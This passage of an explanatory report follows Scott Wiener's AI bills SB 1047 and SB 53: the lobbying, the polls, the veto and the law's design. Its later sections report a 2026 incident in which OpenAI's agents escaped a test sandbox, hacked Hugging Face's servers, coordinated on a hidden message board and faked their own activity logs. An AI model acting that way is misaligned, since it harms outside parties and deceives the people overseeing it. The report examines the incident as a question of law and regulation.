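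Wiener responded on May 20 with *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He complained of "inaccurate, and at times inflammatory" posts but mostly asked for help. He wrote that more than three months remained for amendments, and that his staff would talk to anyone and were planning a town hall. He had already met people from startups, universities and the open-source community since the online attacks began.

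These conversations didn't always go well. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, gave Wiener feedback by phone. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Ng said that Wiener "didn't say much during our call" and that the amendments hadn't dealt with the industry's concerns. Wiener said he had made significant changes in response to criticism. Both were probably right. Wiener had amended the thresholds and the shutdown rule, but Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fake pornography of real people, which no change to the thresholds would have done.

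### Would founders go to jail?

The most alarming claim in the online campaign was that the bill would send startup founders to prison. The claim came from the bill's perjury penalty, which applied only to developers who deliberately lied to the state. The bill had no criminal penalty for training a dangerous model, releasing one or getting a safety test wrong.

The bill applied only to developers of the largest models, so most founders would not have had to certify anything. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Rodriguez that he kept hearing the claim that founders could go to prison, even after Wiener removed the perjury penalty, and from people who should have known better.

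### Investors and founders

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was probably the bill's loudest opponent. In an open letter, the firm argued that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment in AI and small businesses. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, also campaigned against it. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing, "EA just doing EA things."

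Wiener replied to both firms in another public letter, insisting that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety tests or precautions and a catastrophe then followed. This was wrong too. He had written in his own May letter that the attorney general could go to court over an imminent threat, before anyone was hurt. Anthropic also objected that the state could sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened, according to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. Wiener did not narrow these powers until August. His error was less inflammatory than the prison claim, but it concerned the part of the bill that companies cared about most.

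Calvin noticed that the opposition got louder as Wiener weakened the bill. He thought many opponents cared less about its details than about stopping any law that regulated AI models themselves, because they expected other states to copy California. Calvin supported the bill and may have been uncharitable to its opponents, but his theory explains why the amendments won over so few critics.

Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, seems to have worked more quietly. He gave $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021 and helped organize the technology industry behind him. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and listed Tan and the investor Reid Hoffman as other influential opponents. Alexander relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, who had just lost, and he couldn't work out why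 Conway cared so much. His account is reasonable evidence that Conway opposed the bill, but weak evidence of how much Conway influenced Newsom.

On the day of the Assembly vote, a coalition that included the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group called on Newsom to veto the bill, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) made the same request in a September 12 letter to Newsom, on behalf of hundreds of venture capital firms and the companies they fund.

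Some founders disagreed with their investors. Notion, a workplace software startup, and Imbue, a startup that develops AI agents, supported the bill, and Notion's co-founder Simon Last also supported it personally. Supporting it carried little risk for the companies, since neither was likely to spend $100 million training a model. But nearly all the startups that a16z and Y Combinator said they were defending were also unlikely to spend that much.

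Others in the industry liked the bill's goal but not its text. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Goldman that making developers more accountable was in line with his company's earlier positions. But he thought the drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies, charities and groups of volunteer researchers do it too, not just rich companies.

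### The largest AI companies

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter on August 21. It argued that Congress should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing mix of state laws, and suggested that companies would leave California. The call for a federal law was consistent with the position of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023. The argument that companies would leave was weaker. Wiener called it a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill covered any company that sold its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving out of the state would not be enough to escape the law.

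Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters opposing the bill but said little in them about its whistleblower protections, The Markup (2024) reported. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, went further than the company's lobbyists, dismissing many of the dangers as science fiction.

Three of the biggest AI companies were trying to defeat SB 1047, which undercut a popular argument that the bill was a plot by such companies to burden smaller rivals. The bill could still have hurt those rivals more, since a company may oppose a rule even when it does more harm to its competitors. But the $100 million threshold excluded most smaller companies.

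### Where Anthropic ended up

Accounts of Anthropic's position conflict. Alexander wrote that the company "ultimately came out in support", and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* also lists it as a supporter. A polling group that favored the bill accused Anthropic of lobbying against it. Wiener has since said the company never formally supported the bill.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that this kind of regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on how to write safety frameworks. In a July letter, the company offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener made certain changes. Many people read this as opposition, but Calvin says Anthropic was officially neutral at the time. Wiener made some of the changes, and on August 21 Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added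 that the company wasn't certain and that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous to us."

Amodei wrote that California needed some framework for managing frontier AI, whether or not it was SB 1047, but he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic had assessed the bill favorably, but Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Newsom could therefore veto the bill without rejecting a request from the one major lab that had negotiated over it in detail.

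### The employees' letter

On September 9, 2024, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of leading AI labs published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Tech.co gives the number as 113. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and add reasonable safeguards.

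The signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI before he left. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, counted 37 signers whose employers opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those at OpenAI had some reason to be nervous, because the company had until recently made departing employees promise never to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned.

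The 37 signers were a tiny fraction of the staff at those companies, and some probably lived outside San Francisco, so their letter can't show what most AI workers thought. They also had a personal interest in the bill, which would have protected them if they reported dangers at work. But they knew how their companies tested models, and they rejected the claim that SB 1047's requirements were impractical.

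### Scientists and Elon Musk

AI researchers disagreed just as sharply. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. On August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

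Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI," was the most influential academic opponent. She wrote in an op-ed that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem," especially smaller developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Calvin objected that she had described the shutdown requirement as applying to open-source models after release, although the bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. Supporters also complained that the op-ed didn't mention her own AI startup, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. The investment is relevant, but the mistake about shutdowns is a better reason to discount that part of her argument.

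Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August. He said the decision was a "tough call" but that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. His company xAI was training large models and would probably have had to comply, and he had publicly insulted Wiener. Both facts make his endorsement more credible. His support also made it harder for opponents to dismiss SB 1047 as the work of Democrats who disliked technology.

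### Nancy Pelosi

In August, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, then opposed it as well, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed." She cited Li and argued that the federal government was already working on the problem. London Breed, then the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

Pelosi's position attracted suspicion because Wiener hoped to win her House seat when she retired. According to Brice, Wiener might have had to run against her daughter, Christine Pelosi. Alexander repeated a rumor that Pelosi was waging a "shadow campaign" against Wiener, and also wondered about her investments in AI companies.

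Neither theory is needed to explain Pelosi's position. She represented a city full of technology companies and had many friends and donors in the industry. The eight other members of Congress reached the same conclusion without a daughter's political prospects in San Francisco to protect. Family ambition may have made it easier for Pelosi to criticize Wiener publicly, but nobody has shown that it determined her position.

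### Five polls, five answers

Both sides claimed public support. Supporters often quoted a 77 percent figure from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll for one of the bill's sponsors. According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce publicized a very different result just before the final votes. It came from Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

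The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, ran several polls. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports the July results. After critics complained about its questions, AIPI wrote a new set with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, also commissioned a survey from the polling company YouGov and described it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

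| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | A sponsor of the bill | 800 likely California voters | 77% support |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| August 9–12 | Opponents of the bill | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| September 11–13 | A sponsor of the bill | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |
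| September 13–14 | AIPI and Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The wording explains much of the 49-point gap between the May and August polls. In May, the pollsters described a proposal to make companies test powerful AI and add "reasonable safeguards" if it could shut down the power grid or help make biological weapons. They mentioned no drawbacks, and just over three-quarters of voters said yes.

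The August poll was worse. Before asking about SB 1047, the pollsters told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then said the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats." They didn't mention safety tests, catastrophes or the bill's $100 million threshold, and the threshold made the line about small startups badly misleading. Even so, fewer than half of the voters opposed the bill.

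The joint poll is the best of the five. Its main question described the bill's requirements and gave an argument from each side. Opponents warned about harm to open-source AI and the concentration of power, while supporters warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. Ball had good reason to object to a question that favored the bill, so 62 percent support is probably the fairest estimate of how Californians felt after a short explanation.

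Even that number changed when the same voters heard a few more sentences. After hearing longer arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with supporters, but only 48 percent did after hearing which public figures were on each side. Opponents never got above 33 percent, so the bill stayed ahead even without a majority.

### Was support "pushing 80%"?

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that polls, including the joint one, had shown support "pushing 80%" statewide. The joint poll, which one of the bill's critics helped to write, found a clear majority in support, but 18 points below 80 percent. Wiener may have been thinking of the 77 percent support found in California in May, in response to a question that gave only his side's arguments. The 80 percent figure came from a national poll.

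He also said that support was higher among technology workers than among the general public. In AIPI's July poll, 64 percent of voters who worked in technology supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, compared with 59 and 20 percent of all voters. But the margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and would be much larger for technology workers alone. If one voter in ten worked in the industry, the pollsters reached only about 100 of them, and the margin for that group would be at least ten points. The poll therefore suggests that technology workers supported the bill about as much as everyone else.

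These workers were also less supportive of liability, the part of the bill that worried their employers. Sixty percent wanted developers of large models to be liable for catastrophic harm, compared with 70 percent of all voters. The gap on safety testing was only three points. Small samples make these figures uncertain too. The category also includes anyone in California who works in technology, and none of the published results isolates San Francisco or people who build AI models.

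Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that any of this polling meant much. He compared it to asking people whether quasars, the very bright centers of distant galaxies, will end the world, which nobody knows but which sounds scary. He had a point about the details. AIPI's *Poll*, a separate survey during the summer, found that 65 percent of voters supported the bill "as currently written" and that most didn't want it weakened in the ways Anthropic had proposed, but very few of them can have had an opinion on Anthropic's amendments before they were polled.

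Polls like these can still show that Californians leaned toward requiring safety tests when someone explained the choice, but not how much they cared. AIPI itself says that AI matters less to voters than other political issues. A governor could therefore veto a bill with 62 percent support and expect few people to hold it against him, while the investors and companies who opposed it would remember if he signed it.

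### What it cost Wiener

Wiener described the fight over SB 1047 as "exceptionally painful," even though he believed the public agreed with him. "I have supporters who are no longer supporters as a result of it," he said. He didn't name them or say whether they were donors. Technology money had helped him since his first campaign for supervisor, so losing even a few wealthy backers could have hurt him as he prepared to run for Congress.

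In the same 2025 interview, Wiener said that people from AI labs and other technology workers had also been thanking him on the street for the past two years. People who were angry with him were presumably less likely to approach him. He thought both sides had been arguing about an imaginary bill, because opponents described a far more sweeping bill than he had written and some supporters hoped for one.

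## How does SB 53 differ from SB 1047, and why did he change the design?

SB 53 makes large AI companies publish how they manage catastrophic risk and follow what they publish. It doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, and it leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for harm. Wiener dropped these mainly because he needed a bill Newsom would sign. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, and state officials said the law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

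### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with parts of it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered models based on their cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only large ones could give the public "a false sense of security." He also wanted the rules to depend on how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, whereas SB 1047 applied strict standards even to trivial uses of a large model.

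Answering both complaints would require both widening and narrowing the law. In his published response to the veto, Wiener said the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The complaint about uses also fits catastrophic risk poorly, because a model that drafts emails for one customer might help another build a weapon. A regulator who looked only at the model's ordinary uses would miss that danger.

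Newsom also said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that it wasn't based on evidence "patently absurd." He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while he could still amend the bill.

Some people in the industry were delighted by the veto. A popular "hacker house" for AI programmers threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party," according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

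### The working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for the analysis he said was missing. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li's role made it hard for the industry to dismiss the group as a front for the bill's supporters.

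The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. It endorsed no bill but wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months between the two versions. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted that passage prominently in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Newsom had asked for evidence, and Wiener could now cite a report that Newsom had ordered.

The group called its approach "trust, but verify." *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may be wrong by the time it takes effect, but waiting leaves the public unprotected. The state should therefore let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies should check what the companies say.

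This approach suited Wiener in 2025 because he could write a law without settling which precautions work, the question on which Anthropic and others had attacked SB 1047. But the approach depends on checking, and SB 53 provides much less of that than SB 1047 would have.

### How the bill grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as only a statement of intent. He then added the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. Parts of his failed transit bills had also returned in other bills, but this time he had the rest of the bill ready to add. After the group's final report, he added the disclosure requirements that became the core of the law.

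The last big changes came on September 5, about a week before the final vote. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists them as the amendments that created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the law is formally called. Most of them weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. They had to report some kinds of incident only if the incident caused actual harm.

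The final text of SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of a frontier model only if the theft leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* highlighted this weaker rule on reporting hacks and described critics' fears that such changes left loopholes.

Wiener had also tried to keep outside audits. A summer draft would have required them from 2030, but that requirement was dropped before the final vote. A provision letting the attorney general update the law's definitions was also dropped. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature replaced that power.

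Softening the bill did not win Wiener more votes in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a final Senate vote of 29–8, compared with 30–9 for SB 1047. The legislature had already passed the stronger bill, so Wiener probably made the concessions to get Newsom's signature. When Newsom signed the bill on September 29, his office quoted Wiener thanking him for "working with us to refine the legislation," which is the help Wiener said he hadn't received in 2024. In 2026, Wiener told KQED for *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he and the governor had worked hard on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign."

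### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," defined in the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) as anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law drops SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold.

Most of the demanding rules in SB 53 apply only to "large frontier developers," meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from affiliated companies counts, so a big company can't avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

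Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive and large-scale models. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold but exempts the smaller companies above it from most of the requirements, so it does even less about small but dangerous models. Newsom signed it anyway, so this objection, though the most quoted part of his veto message, evidently wasn't decisive. The change that mattered was in what the law required companies to do.

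The law defines a catastrophe more strictly than SB 1047 did. One incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, twice SB 1047's figure. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
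- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts loss of control into the law explicitly, although Wiener had said little about it when he was promoting SB 1047.

### What companies must do

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

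Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller company only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and how to contact the company. A large company must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Companies can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

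Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

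The Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of "critical safety incidents." Frontier developers have 15 days from discovering one to report it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
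- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The fourth kind applies even if no one is hurt. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," so that companies can test whether a model will lie without reporting every lie. Wiener's office called this the first requirement of its kind in the world.

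SB 53's whistleblower protection covers fewer people than SB 1047's would have. It applies only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, not to contractors or advisors. Other employees can still rely on California's general law on reporting violations. Covered employees get strong protection. If one shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for complaints and report the complaints to their directors every quarter.

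Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would face no fine under it, though the state might be able to use its general law against unlawful business practices.

### Can a lab say it has no policy?

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which it defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Wiener has said that a lab could simply state that it has no policy, but that is wrong for large developers. Such a statement wouldn't meet the definition, and the company could owe a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

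He is right about frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which need no framework. He may also have meant that a large company can commit to little on a particular subject. For instance, the law requires it to describe its approach to outside testing, but it could arguably answer that it does none.

His remark does fit the spirit of the law, which sets almost no minimum for what a framework must contain. SB 1047 required enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following its plan. SB 53 has no such rule, and it fines companies that break their own promises. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little and word its promises vaguely. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early, because they will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

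### One model, two companies

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a model. That buys about 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the price Wiener's office assumed in 2024, roughly $100 million for 10^26, which puts the model above the threshold in both bills. Now suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue trains an identical model with its investors' money.

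| | SB 1047, either company | SB 53, $2 billion company | SB 53, $50 million startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required before training | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Prohibited | Allowed, unless its own framework rules it out | Allowed |
| Public report on release | Not required | Basic facts and summaries of risk tests | Basic facts |
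| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15 million, then $45 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | None |

SB 1047 ignored revenue, so it would have treated the two companies alike. SB 53 treats them differently, which is hard to justify in this case because the startup's model is just as dangerous, and a company that can raise $150 million for a training run can afford to write a safety plan. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to a young AI lab, which may raise large sums long before it has much to sell. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since the law's opening section says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

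Wiener conceded a lot on penalties. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is 0.05 percent of the larger company's annual revenue. But SB 53's penalties can apply to a missing document, while SB 1047's larger penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 is broader in one respect. If cheaper computing cut the cost of the same training run to $60 million, SB 1047 would no longer cover either company, but SB 53 would still cover both.

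### What Wiener gave up and what he got

The biggest thing SB 53 dropped from SB 1047 was liability for failing to take reasonable care. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." The law's introductory findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care," but those findings create no duty.

Dropping the shutdown requirement also mattered, perhaps more than it seemed to at the time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. But the version left after the 2024 amendments was a modest precaution against losing control of a model.

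Dropping audits weakened the "verify" half of the working group's formula. The state learns about a company's safety mostly from the company, its employees or outside researchers the company chooses to let in.

In return, Wiener got public information that SB 1047 would not have produced, above all the summaries of risk tests that large companies must publish with each new model. His office noted that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more detail, but privately to a government agency. SB 53 also makes a company's published promises binding, which addresses the complaint about relying on voluntary pledges that Wiener had heard at dinners in 2023. SB 53 became law, and *Trust but Verify* says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

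### A calmer reception

Anthropic, which had stopped just short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. It said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. SB 53 closely resembled half of the compromise Anthropic had offered Wiener in July 2024. It included the published frameworks but not the liability that went with them, so the law was weaker than that compromise.

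Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. OpenAI again preferred national rules to a patchwork of state laws. The bill partly addressed that preference by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI still lobbied against the bill (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

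Dean Ball, who fought SB 1047, suggested in 2024 that it be split into parts, and SB 53 began much that way. He praised the result as a win for the reasonable people in the debate. He later served as an adviser on the Carnegie report and has since gone to work for OpenAI.

Critics have also said that the law suits large companies, and it does in the sense that it requires little of them. According to the law's text, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Wiener's office used this to argue for the bill, saying that turning voluntary commitments into law would create "a level playing field."

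The more serious version of the charge is that big companies welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals. That is hard to believe of SB 53, which requires so little of companies under the revenue threshold.

### The first year

SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. Under SB 53, a large company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons, which at least lets outsiders notice.

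Incident reports are much harder to track because the law keeps them confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year, starting January 1, 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported.

She had called the hearing about OpenAI. Earlier that summer, the company had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer system without general internet access. KQED reported that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, moved from machine to machine until they got online, and identified Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as a possible source of the test's answers. They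 broke into its servers with stolen credentials.

METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, later found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had discovered a hidden message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

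Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED had reached the same conclusion in July, reasoning that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The law's text is less clear than that. Nobody was injured, so the hack doesn't count as a loss of control under the law's narrow definition. But the rule on deception requires no injury, and agents that fake their logs seem to be deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. The exclusion for tests applies only to those designed to bring out deception, and this test was meant to measure hacking. OpenAI's best defense is probably that the deception didn't show a "materially increased catastrophic risk," since a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously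 hurt or $1 billion in damage, though that is debatable. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August.

European law was clearer. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable under it, but warned that future incidents might not be.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. Its final text required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including by a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued about how much the risk had increased, but the bill had no exception for tests and didn't require an injury.

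It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and stronger precautions could have helped prevent incidents like this. An auditor might have noticed poor monitoring, but could easily have missed a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. An audit would have helped most clearly after the attack. OpenAI chose which outside researchers to let in and limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had seen irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal duty to assess the company's compliance could not have accepted those terms so easily.

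Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they didn't regret it.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It was the first major lab to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would bring back something like the pre-release duties in SB 1047, which OpenAI had also opposed.

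Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted an expert who thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same precautions. OpenAI had said its own new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." This objection is stronger against a monitoring rule than against SB 53 as it stands, because a monitoring rule might apply to every frontier developer. But a small company's model can also break into someone else's servers, so exempting small companies would solve only part of the problem.

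### The attorney general sues

Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to prepare for more AI cases. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then issued a subpoena around the start of October. He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

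The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It says OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

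Some of this sounds like a case under SB 53, which penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the complaint's title page cites two much older and broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta may have been looking for stronger remedies. SB 53's enforcement section allows only penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while under the older laws he is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it works. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to existing law rather than replace it.

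In 2024, Wiener told worried developers that California law already made them liable for the harm they caused, with or without SB 1047. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit based on that kind of general law.

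## Have his own views on AI changed since 2023?

Wiener is much more worried about AI than he used to be, or at least much more willing to say so. In the summer of 2024 he told interviewers that he was not a "doomer," someone who expects AI to end in disaster. By December 2026 he wanted Congress to stop companies from building AI that improves itself and to cap the computing power they use for research. But he has always been excited about the technology and has never trusted the companies' voluntary promises, and he still puts catastrophic risk at the center of AI safety law.

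### How dangerous does he think AI is?

In February 2024, about two weeks after he introduced SB 1047, Wiener told Albergotti that AI was "so exciting" and added, "Let's just be safe about it." That July he told Piper that AI might bring a cure for cancer, treatments for many viruses and breakthroughs in clean energy. He also said he was "not a doomer in any respect." Some opponents were calling people who worried about AI safety a cult, so he had a reason to distance himself from the more pessimistic ones.

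In the August 2024 interview by Frazier and colleagues, Kevin Frazier asked Wiener for his "p(doom)," the probability he gives to an AI catastrophe. Wiener didn't name a number, but said he thought Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15 percent, which he called "still concerning." He said he was focused on harms like criminals shutting down the power grid, not on robots taking over, because the grid was something "people can get their heads around."

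That seems partly to reflect his choice of examples. SB 1047 included protections against loss of control, so his silence about that danger in 2024 is weak evidence that he dismissed it.

A year later he was a little more somber. In the September 2025 interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he called the conversation about AI "in some ways, existential." But he still talked mostly about bad actors misusing models and wanted to reduce risk rather than eliminate it, saying that even if you never left your basement, the ceiling might fall in.

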